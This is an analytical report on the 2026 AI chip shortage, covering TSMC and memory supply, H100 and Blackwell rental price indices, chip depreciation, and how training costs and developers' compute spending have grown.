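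Computing power can grow faster than wafer production because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer. If that improvement were 30% a year, for example, a 2.5-fold annual increase in computing power would still require 1.9 times as many AI wafers each year. TSMC expects its total revenue to rise by about 44% in 2026, and part of that comes from higher-priced products rather than more wafers. The rest of the increase in AI wafers has to come from capacity that now serves other customers. As their share shrinks, AI growth will depend more on how fast TSMC builds new capacity.

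### When supply might catch up

TSMC's public forecasts became less optimistic during 2026. CNAS reports that in April CEO C.C. Wei did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. In June he told shareholders that this would take "a long time" (Morales, 2026). When an analyst asked in July whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei did not answer directly, but said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip in between.

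TSMC's C.C. Wei reportedly said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, yet *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him calling supply "a little bit tight" in June 2026. The company's spending is better evidence than these imprecise remarks. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept the new figure in October. TSMC then had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, and Wei expected 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) cites forecasts for TSMC's 2027 investment of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg.

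The memory makers expect a long shortage too. Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that supply would remain well below demand "for the foreseeable future", and SK Hynix's chief executive said the shortage could last until 2030. The evidence from late 2026 is thinner. *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investment newsletter Money Morning, reports that Micron has already sold much of its 2027 output and that the shortage could worsen into 2028. It also reports that AMD now plans supply with its partners three to five years ahead instead of one or two. Producers benefit from predicting scarcity because it supports their prices, but long-term orders suggest that customers believe them.

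New competitors are unlikely to ease the shortage much earlier. Elon Musk wants his planned Terafab to make a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, but he calls the schedule very uncertain.

Many investors expect the shortage to give way to a glut. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis found that this expectation was keeping shares in GPU cloud companies near the bottom of their recent range, even though GPU rents were rising. SemiAnalysis disagreed with the investors, but the industry's history gives their view some support. Several fabs will open within about a year of each other in 2027 and 2028, and TSMC will have to pay for them whether or not demand is still growing. Some of today's orders may also be inflated. Inflated orders are more expensive than they were during the pandemic, because the long contracts described earlier make developers pay even for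 capacity they don't use. But most of those contracts are with cloud companies, so they don't guarantee that anyone will keep buying TSMC's wafers.

If data centres open late, chips could also pile up while computing remains scarce. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) reports that by June, construction had begun on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. TSMC sent teams to inspect the sites and their power supplies. Wei said in October that the results were good and that the cloud companies were ready, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). He still described TSMC's plans for 2027 as cautious, because high component prices were hurting sales of consumer devices.

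## How a shortage changes the price of compute

When chip supply can't grow quickly, extra demand for computing raises the price, leaves some customers waiting, or does both. For small changes, the rise in price is roughly:

percentage rise in price ≈ percentage rise in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The rise in demand is how much more customers would buy at the old price. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1%. Suppose demand grows by 20% and the demand elasticity is 0.5. With a supply elasticity of 2, the price rises by 8% and suppliers deliver 16% more. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by 33% and suppliers deliver only 3% more.

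These elasticities are invented for the example, but over a few months the elasticity of AI chip supply is much closer to 0.1 than to 2, because new fabs take years to open. Existing chips can add only a little supply. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters, but customers who already had on-demand machines were refusing to give them back.

Demand also responded weakly to price at first. SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. That looked less certain by the end of the year. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that companies were using more AI but growth in their spending had slowed sharply because the price of tokens had plunged. An economist at the business-payments company Ramp said the heaviest users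 were slowing their spending the most. An AI company that earns less per token can keep paying higher rents only if each chip produces enough additional tokens.

### Why some prices barely move

On-demand prices are a poor guide to a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change these prices, so a change in demand first affects the share of machines in use. A provider cuts its price if too many machines stand idle and raises it once all of them are in use, so posted prices stay flat for months and then jump.

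SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history that fits this account. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. From February, the table lists them only as "Sold Out". If customers want 120 machines at the posted price and the provider has 100, one request in six goes unmet and the price doesn't change.

Contract prices react sooner because providers and customers negotiate each one. Providers can also ask for longer commitments and larger prepayments, or hold chips back until they find the customers they want. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers, and customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible use of a B200 on Amazon's cloud.

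Further up the supply chain, paying more may not secure extra capacity. CNAS notes that long-term contracts tie up much of the capacity for making wafers and memory, so that any extra is "unavailable at any price". It expects well-funded AI companies to absorb the higher cost of computing and academic researchers to lose access.

### H100 rental prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices are the longest consistent record. They come from a survey of more than 100 market participants, and each range covers the middle half of the prices reported.

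| Period | One-year contract, dollars per chip-hour | Midpoint | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 2.85–3.15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 |
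| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | Sold out |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out |

During the 2023 shortage, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. The price then fell by 44% in two and a half years, or about 21% a year. That is slower than the 33% annual fall in the price of computing implied by Epoch AI's trend for new chips. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the rental price rose by 38%, returning to its mid-2024 level.

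In April 2026, the midpoint price for one-year H100 rental contracts was still a fifth below the price in early 2023. This doesn't support CNAS's claim in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier.

Prices for the rest of 2026 come mostly from short-term rentals. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing, which put the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 for 28 November. The H100 was more expensive than in the spring, but its price followed no clear trend after the summer.

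Prices rose more steeply for some contract renewals. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia told investors in November that multi-year renewals for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, cost up to twice the original price. The cloud company IREN also said it had contracted H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. The original contracts were probably cheap. Doubling a rate of $1.70 gives $3.40, close to Ornn's September price, but doubling a typical 2023 rate would give $6, about twice the short-term market price of an H100.

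Rents for newer chips rose much more than rents for the H100. From January to the autumn, they rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to calculations by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from Ornn's data, reported by Asianet Newsable. The B300's rent rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

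In late November some of these prices fell. The price of the B300 dropped 7% to $7.19 after the US tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones. According to a SemiAnalysis note cited in *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), SpaceX had cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rent fell from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic was returning chips.

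SpaceX cut its B300 price from $15.50, which was far above the market, to $11, which was close to the $10.85 that EconoTimes reported that week. The cut is therefore weaker evidence of a glut than a fall in the market price would be. In the same week, B200 prices rose by 4.7% and H200 prices by 14.7%.

### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October, an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, which usually come at a discount. The advertised median takes 36 listed rates from 34 providers, so a company with a few dozen chips can count as much as one with thousands. A provider can list a price that nobody has paid, and in a shortage the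 listing may remain after the chips are no longer available.

A price rise can also be hard to see in an index that mixes different kinds of rental. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 combines its contract survey with prices collected from cloud companies, and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The index stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, even though the price of one-year contracts rose by 38% in the last five months of that period.

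The contract's length affects the price at least as much. IREN said it had signed a five-year agreement worth $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, and a shorter one worth more than $40 million. If both were for GB300s, at SemiAnalysis's figure of about 480 chips per megawatt, the rates would be about $5.20 and $9.50 per chip-hour. Two accurate indices can therefore differ by 80% for the same chip if they track contracts of different lengths. For the B300, EconoTimes' late-November figure was about 50% above the one in The Business Times.

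Several companies are trying to establish a standard price. CF Benchmarks (2026), which designed an index for on-demand H100s at specialist cloud companies, says the market has no widely established reference price. In December, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for oil and other commodities, announced daily prices for on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, citing Bloomberg, notes that most deals in this market are private and that Platts so far covers only immediate rentals. SemiAnalysis's one-year series is more useful than any of these for estimating a training budget, although it also leaves out the four- and five-year agreements that supply the largest developers.

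Many of the organisations that publish prices also do business in the market:

- SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself and helps AI developers find chips.
- Ornn finds capacity for startups that want short-term contracts, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. The exchange operator ICE plans futures based on Ornn's index, which, as Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports, uses only completed transactions. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund led an early investment in Ornn.
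- Silicon Data says that it doesn't broker computing. But its chief executive, Carmen Li, introduces herself in WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale* as also the head of Compute Exchange, a GPU marketplace.
- Liquid Compute, the source of the B300 prices in The Business Times, is building an exchange for computing capacity.

These companies see prices that outsiders never see because they take part in the market. They also have a reason to present computing as scarce, volatile and worth hedging, so their figures are more reliable when a company without that incentive reports similar ones.

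### What the increase does to a large training run

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes 69.4 million chip-hours. The table applies the different H100 prices to it.

| Price used | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $163 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $190 million |
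| Ornn, September 2026 | 3.28 | $228 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | 3.53 | $245 million |

Only the two contract prices are directly comparable, and based on them, the cost of the run rose by $45 million in five months. A developer with a fixed budget of $118 million could afford only 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March. The choice of index had an even larger effect, changing the October cost estimate by $55 million.

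The 38% increase in rents cancelled about ten months of progress at the 49% annual improvement in computing per dollar that Epoch AI measured for new chips. The renter also missed the improvement that would normally have come during those five months. If rents had followed the trend from October, they would have fallen to $1.44, so at $2.35 the renter was about 15 months behind it.

These costs assume that the developer has a use for the chips after the run. With 50,000 H100s, the run would take 58 days, but a one-year contract for that many chips costs just over $1 billion at March's price.

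### Why newer chips save renters so little

The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without sparsity, compared with 10¹⁵ for the H100. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The September prices come from Ornn and the November prices from EconoTimes. The figures in the last two columns are based on an assumed 40% utilisation for every chip.

| Chip | Price, September | Price, November | FLOP per dollar, September | FLOP per dollar, November |
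|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 | – | $10.85 | – | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |

In September, a B200 cost twice as much to rent as an H100 and provided only about 9% more computing per dollar. That advantage would disappear if the B200 ran at 37% utilisation instead of 40%, which is quite possible because newer chips are harder to keep supplied with data. By late November, the B200 provided 30% less computing per dollar than the H100.

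A chip's rent depends on what customers can earn with it, and many rent chips to run models, where memory matters more than in training. In November the H200, which has more memory than the H100, cost 2.3 times as much, although it does arithmetic no faster. SemiAnalysis also found that some large models run best on the newest systems, while H100s can be the best value for training. When new chips are scarce, providers can charge for how well the chips run models, and a developer who rents them for training pays for advantages it may hardly use.

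Renting the newer B200 can still make sense for training. A developer who needs results quickly can finish sooner than with the same number of H100s, and very large models may not fit comfortably in the H100's memory. The B200 would also have an advantage when training with 4-bit numbers.

### Owners, new buyers and renters

New chips can offer more computing per dollar while rents are rising because the improvement is measured against purchase prices, which rise much less than rents in a shortage. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices for eight-GPU servers that work out to $40,555 per chip for a new H100 server and $68,035 for a B300 server. The B300 server costs 1.68 times as much and is 2.25 times as fast, so it offers about a third more speed per dollar. At the rental prices EconoTimes gave for late November, the B300 was about 40% worse value than the H100.

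The next table compares what different developers pay. For buyers, it adds 23% to the server price to cover the network, as in the earlier H100 example, and spreads the total over four years. It leaves out electricity and the building.

| Who pays | Dollars per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Renter with a one-year H100 contract from October 2025 | 1.70 | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| New buyer, H100 | 1.42 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
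| New buyer, B300 | 2.39 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| New short-term renter, H100, November 2026 | 2.95 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| New short-term renter, B300, November 2026 | 7.19 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

A new buyer of B300s gets about three times as much computing per dollar as someone who rents them by the hour. Even after the hourly rent fell to $7.19, 13 months of rent would pay for the server, before running costs. In India, rents rose by 20% to 70% in a year, and Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that the increase pushed growing companies to buy chips or sign three-year contracts.

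Most renters can't easily switch to buying, because a buyer needs the money up front, a data centre with power, and a supplier willing to deliver. Some rental agreements are becoming more like purchases. The customer in IREN's five-year agreement, for example, prepaid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. IREN borrowed $6.5 billion for GPUs between May and November at interest rates of 6% to 9.5%. Buyers also risk rents falling before their chips arrive.

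Purchase prices also depend on location. ITHome, citing the Financial Times, reports that a B300 system cost 18.5 million yuan in China in October 2026, about 4.6 times the international price of about $600,000. US export rules therefore raised hardware prices in China. A few weeks later, they also lowered rental prices elsewhere by freeing chips that Chinese companies had been expected to use.

Developers with old contracts or their own chips keep paying the old price until the contract expires or they need more capacity. Until then, the cash cost of a training run stays the same, but its opportunity cost rises. An owner who uses H100s for training gives up the chance to rent them out at $2.95 an hour or to serve customers with them.

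### How memory costs reach the renter

Memory was the first component to make servers much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 would be about four times higher than a year earlier for one common type of server memory and about five times higher for another. Server makers then raised prices by significantly more than their costs had risen, to protect their margins.

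Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that sellers add to their prices. If a $300,000 server contains $15,000 of memory and the price of memory rises fivefold, the server maker's cost goes up by $60,000. Raising the server's price by $60,000 would be a pass-through of 100%, and raising it by $75,000 would be 125%. SemiAnalysis's account implies a pass-through above 100% but doesn't give a figure.

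Higher server prices raise rents for existing H100s by lowering the expected return on new clusters, though they don't directly raise the cost of running the chips that providers already own. When operators put off installations in early 2026, customers were left competing for the chips that were already running. The higher rents then encouraged other providers to order hardware before it became even more expensive, which put more upward pressure on server prices. SemiAnalysis saw a similar spiral in the 2023–24 shortage but thought the server market had matured enough to avoid a full repeat.

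Memory costs explain only a small part of the increase in rents. Spread over a four-year life, an extra $10,000 per chip adds 29 cents an hour to the cost. The B300's rent rose by $3.17 an hour in the year to October 2026. For costs alone to cause that, the price per chip would have had to rise by about $111,000, which is more than Hashrate Index's entire asking price of $68,035. Most of the increase must have gone to providers as extra profit or, where they had borrowed or bought at high prices, to lenders and server makers.

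### How fast old chips lose value

Before the shortage, many people in the industry expected the H100 to lose value quickly once Blackwell chips became plentiful. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis described GPU rental as a buyers' market with falling prices, and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "you couldn't even give Hoppers away" once Blackwell was shipping in volume. Later that year the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years.

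SemiAnalysis's one-year prices allow a rough test of six-year straight-line depreciation, which removes a sixth of the original value each year. On that line, the H100's rent would have fallen from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.78 in October 2025 and $1.53 in April 2026. It actually fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, less than 5% below the line, then rose to $2.40 in April 2026, 57% above it. Andreessen Horowitz's calculation for several chips gave a similar result, with rents 9% to 143% above the line.

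Resale prices also held up. Hashrate Index puts refurbished H100 servers at $30,750 per chip, 24% below new ones. A comparable server cost about $49,000 per chip in 2023, based on the earlier estimate of $30,000 for the chip and 64% more for the rest of the server. If the refurbished servers date from 2023, they have kept about 62% of their original price. Under Cottier and colleagues' rule that a chip keeps 72% of its value each year, they would have kept only 37% after three years. But the Hashrate Index figures are asking prices, and sellers may have to accept less.

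The forecasts of rapid decline assumed that customers could get the newer chips. When they can't, their only alternative to an old chip is no chip, so old chips can hold their price or even gain value. By September 2026, Huang had changed his view and described Nvidia's computing hardware as durable and in high demand for rental, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

An H100 would be worth much less for training if B300s were easy to get. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour. With a 30% mark-up, it would rent for $2.94, almost the same as the H100's actual rent in late November. Since a B300 does 2.25 times as much arithmetic, an H100 would have to rent for about $1.30 an hour to compete, less than half its November price. Owners would probably keep it running, because that rent would still cover its electricity. IREN's contracts suggest that providers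 expect something like this drop in rents. IREN accepts far less per hour for a five-year commitment than for a short one, although a large prepayment and a guaranteed income also justify part of the discount.

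## What developers spend on training and what the money buys

Higher chip rental prices reduce what a given budget buys, but the largest developers have raised their budgets so fast that they still get more compute every year. Few of them publish what a model cost to train, so researchers estimate it from the chips used and how long training took.

### What a training run costs

The most thorough study is by Cottier and colleagues, who looked at models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They selected 41 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and estimated costs in three ways:

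- The amortised method charges a run with the value that its chips, servers and network lose while the run uses them, and adds the electricity.
- The cloud method multiplies the run's chip-hours by a rental price.
- The full-development method adds experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. It takes much more work, so the researchers applied it to only four models.

The table gives the growth in cost under the first two methods, and the growth in the purchase price of the hardware used.

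| Measure | Models | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times (2.0–2.9) |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times (2.4–3.7) |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times (2.1–3.1) |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times (2.1–3.0) |

The methods show similar growth in costs but different cost levels. Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average as amortised estimates, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. By the amortised method, the most expensive run in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run.

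Chips make up 44% of the amortised cost on average, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. The server and network shares are approximate because they come from fixed ratios. The breakdown omits the building. For a complete one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion in up-front costs and $0.9 billion a year in running costs. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

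Staff are a large expense once the whole development of a model is counted. Across the four models, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost is company shares given to employees. Without the shares, staff make up at most a third of the total. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google's TPUs are cheap for Google and partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, whose working time is a guess.

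### Why the newer growth figure is higher

Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. It doesn't give the period or method behind this figure or explain the change from 2.4, but two differences probably account for most of the change.

Google didn't sell TPUs during the years studied, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth in training costs to 3.0 times a year, with an interval that includes 3.5.

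The other is the choice of models and years. Cottier and colleagues covered AI models of every kind from 2016, while the dashboard concentrates on leading language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown 5 times a year. If FLOP per dollar rises by about 40% a year, the cost of training these models has to grow about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4), which is close to the figure of 3.5. If Epoch AI derived that figure from its compute trend, it isn't independent evidence of what developers spend.

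If the cost of the most expensive run grew from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027 at the lower growth rate and $4.7 billion at the higher one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, an amount above the lower trend.

### The cost of the largest clusters

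A developer also needs a cluster big enough for the run. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.9 a year. In their data, the leading system cost about $200 million in 2019 (Summit, at a US government laboratory) and $7 billion in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus).

Cluster costs grew 1.9 times a year, while Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4 times a year. The main reason for the gap is that training runs got about 1.4 times longer each year, and a longer run uses up more of the value of the same machines. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives growth of 2.7 times a year in the cost of a run, which is more than enough to explain the 2.4. Rising staff costs, which Pilz and colleagues also cite, can't explain the gap because the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy. The sample used by Pilz and colleagues also includes government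 systems, which have grown more slowly than company systems.

Training runs have been getting longer, but Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is uneconomic, and expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. After that, developers can keep up the growth in compute only by using more chips at once. This leaves the amortised cost of each operation the same, but the money needed up front rises faster.

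Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030:

| | March 2025 (Colossus) | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Speed, in H100s | 200,000 | 500,000 | 3 million | 20 million |

The building would add about $90 billion in 2030. Pilz and colleagues thought developers could find the money and the chips, since two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production. They were more doubtful about power, because 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they expected developers to split runs between sites.

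By November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, was ahead of this schedule. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, while the extrapolation gives one million for June 2027. The comparison is rough because the extrapolation is based on 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI may count faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

The price of the largest cluster is a poor guide to the training budget. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so companies could use most of that capacity for other work.

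### How much of the growth comes from spending

Since training compute equals spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, Epoch AI's figures can be checked against one another. Spending growth of 3.5 times a year and a 1.49-fold improvement in chips multiply to 5.2, close to the reported 5. Because the factors multiply, their contributions have to be compared using logarithms:

share from spending = log 3.5 ÷ (log 3.5 + log 1.49) ≈ 76%

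About three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore comes from spending more, and a quarter from getting more compute for each dollar. The spending and chip trends together match the compute trend closely, but this is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020, the chip trend starts in 2023 and is adjusted for inflation, and the spending trend has no stated dates.

A calculation that leaves out the 3.5 gives similar results. The table shows how fast spending must have risen for compute to grow fivefold a year, using three of the earlier estimates of chip improvement.

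| Growth in FLOP per dollar | Implied growth in spending | Share of compute growth from spending |
|---|---|---|
| 33% a year | 3.8 times | 82% |
| 41% a year | 3.5 times | 79% |
| 49% a year | 3.4 times | 75% |

The supercomputer data give a similar result. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and run length by 1.4, so the compute available for a run grew by a factor of 3.5, while its cost grew by 2.7. Spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth in compute. For cheaper computing to contribute as much as spending, FLOP per dollar would have to grow by about 124% a year, far more than any of the price-performance studies found.

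With a fixed budget and the 49% annual improvement, a developer would need almost six years to increase training compute tenfold. When training compute grows fivefold a year, the same increase takes 17 months.

### What the leading companies spend

Company accounts give more recent figures, but they cover all computing, including serving customers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

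OpenAI started from a higher level, with a 2025 cloud bill that was reportedly more than $15 billion, about three times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, which would triple the bill again. Its best-known longer-term plan is Stargate, a data-centre project announced in 2025 with up to $500 billion of investment over four years. That money is for construction and equipment, so it can't simply be added to the yearly cloud bills.

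OpenAI has also disclosed that the electrical capacity it uses rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase. If spending tripled each year, it grew ninefold over the same two years, so each dollar bought about 37% more computing capacity per year. That is within the range of the chip studies, although the calculation compares capacity at the end of each year with spending over the whole year.

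Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.6 million H100s for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

Only a small part of this spending goes to the final training run. The rest pays for experiments, data generated by other models, models that are never released, and answering users' requests. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final run's share for three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

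| Developer | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies' filings give total research spending but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP for each released model to dollars with the renter's formula, mostly assuming utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

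The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the company's total still includes video research. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments usually leave chips idle more of the time.

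Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run 25% to 83% of the total. Their total included only the work leading to one model, while Denain and Wu's included everything the company spent on research computing. Denain and Wu's estimate is more useful for working out how much of a company's budget is left for a final run.

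The split between research and serving customers varies more. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, but used more for research in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 split at 60 to 40, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving users.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's stock-market filing. At most 27% went to serving paying customers and up to 7% to free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate training from internal use, such as employees writing code with Anthropic's model, Claude. A year earlier, up to 44% of compute spending went to serving paying customers.

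If Anthropic's final runs took the same 10% to 23% of research compute as at the other three companies, it spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on them in six months. The lower sum would buy about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at the March 2026 contract price, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ on TPUs at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for Anthropic. That compute would be divided among all the models trained in that period. The filing doesn't confirm that Anthropic's share is similar, but if it is, converting the company's whole compute bill into FLOP would overstate the compute used in its final runs by a factor of about 7 to 16.

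### What gives way when compute is scarce

When a company can't get enough chips, its products and its research compete for the ones it has. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes such a shortage at OpenAI as of April 2026. The company announced the closure of Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. Use of its models through its programming interface had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for capacity at short notice and that OpenAI was shelving projects because it didn't have enough.

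Anthropic rationed its customers' use of Claude instead. In late March it changed the limits on how much subscribers could use in one session, and temporarily doubled the allowance at quiet times of day to spread the load. Its service for programmers was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Large cloud companies usually achieve 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

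The reported purpose of the Sora decision was to move computing from one group of customers to another, although it is sometimes taken as a sign that training was crowding out products. Anthropic's accounts are more informative about research. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute, yet the share of compute it used for paying customers fell. The shortage therefore seems to have affected its customers more than its researchers, at least in the first half of 2026. Better software may also have reduced that share by serving the same customers with fewer chips.

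Holding chips back for research became more expensive during this time, as Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the company supplemented rationing by buying $5 billion of short-term capacity, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute then fell to about $1.70.

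Because final runs use so little of the total, a shortage needn't make them smaller. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers, 63 for experiments and 7 for final runs. To serve twice as many customers without new chips or better software, it has to take 30 units from research. If it took them all from experiments, cutting those almost in half, the next model would still be trained on as much compute as planned, but the company would have tested fewer ideas for improving it.

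### Revenue, investors and credit

Developers pay for compute with revenue, share sales and borrowing. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) named investment as a possible bottleneck, because developers can raise enough money only if investors expect AI to earn it back.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown quickly enough to support its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $17 billion and its compute cost nearly $10 billion. Its operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge linked to a donation programme.

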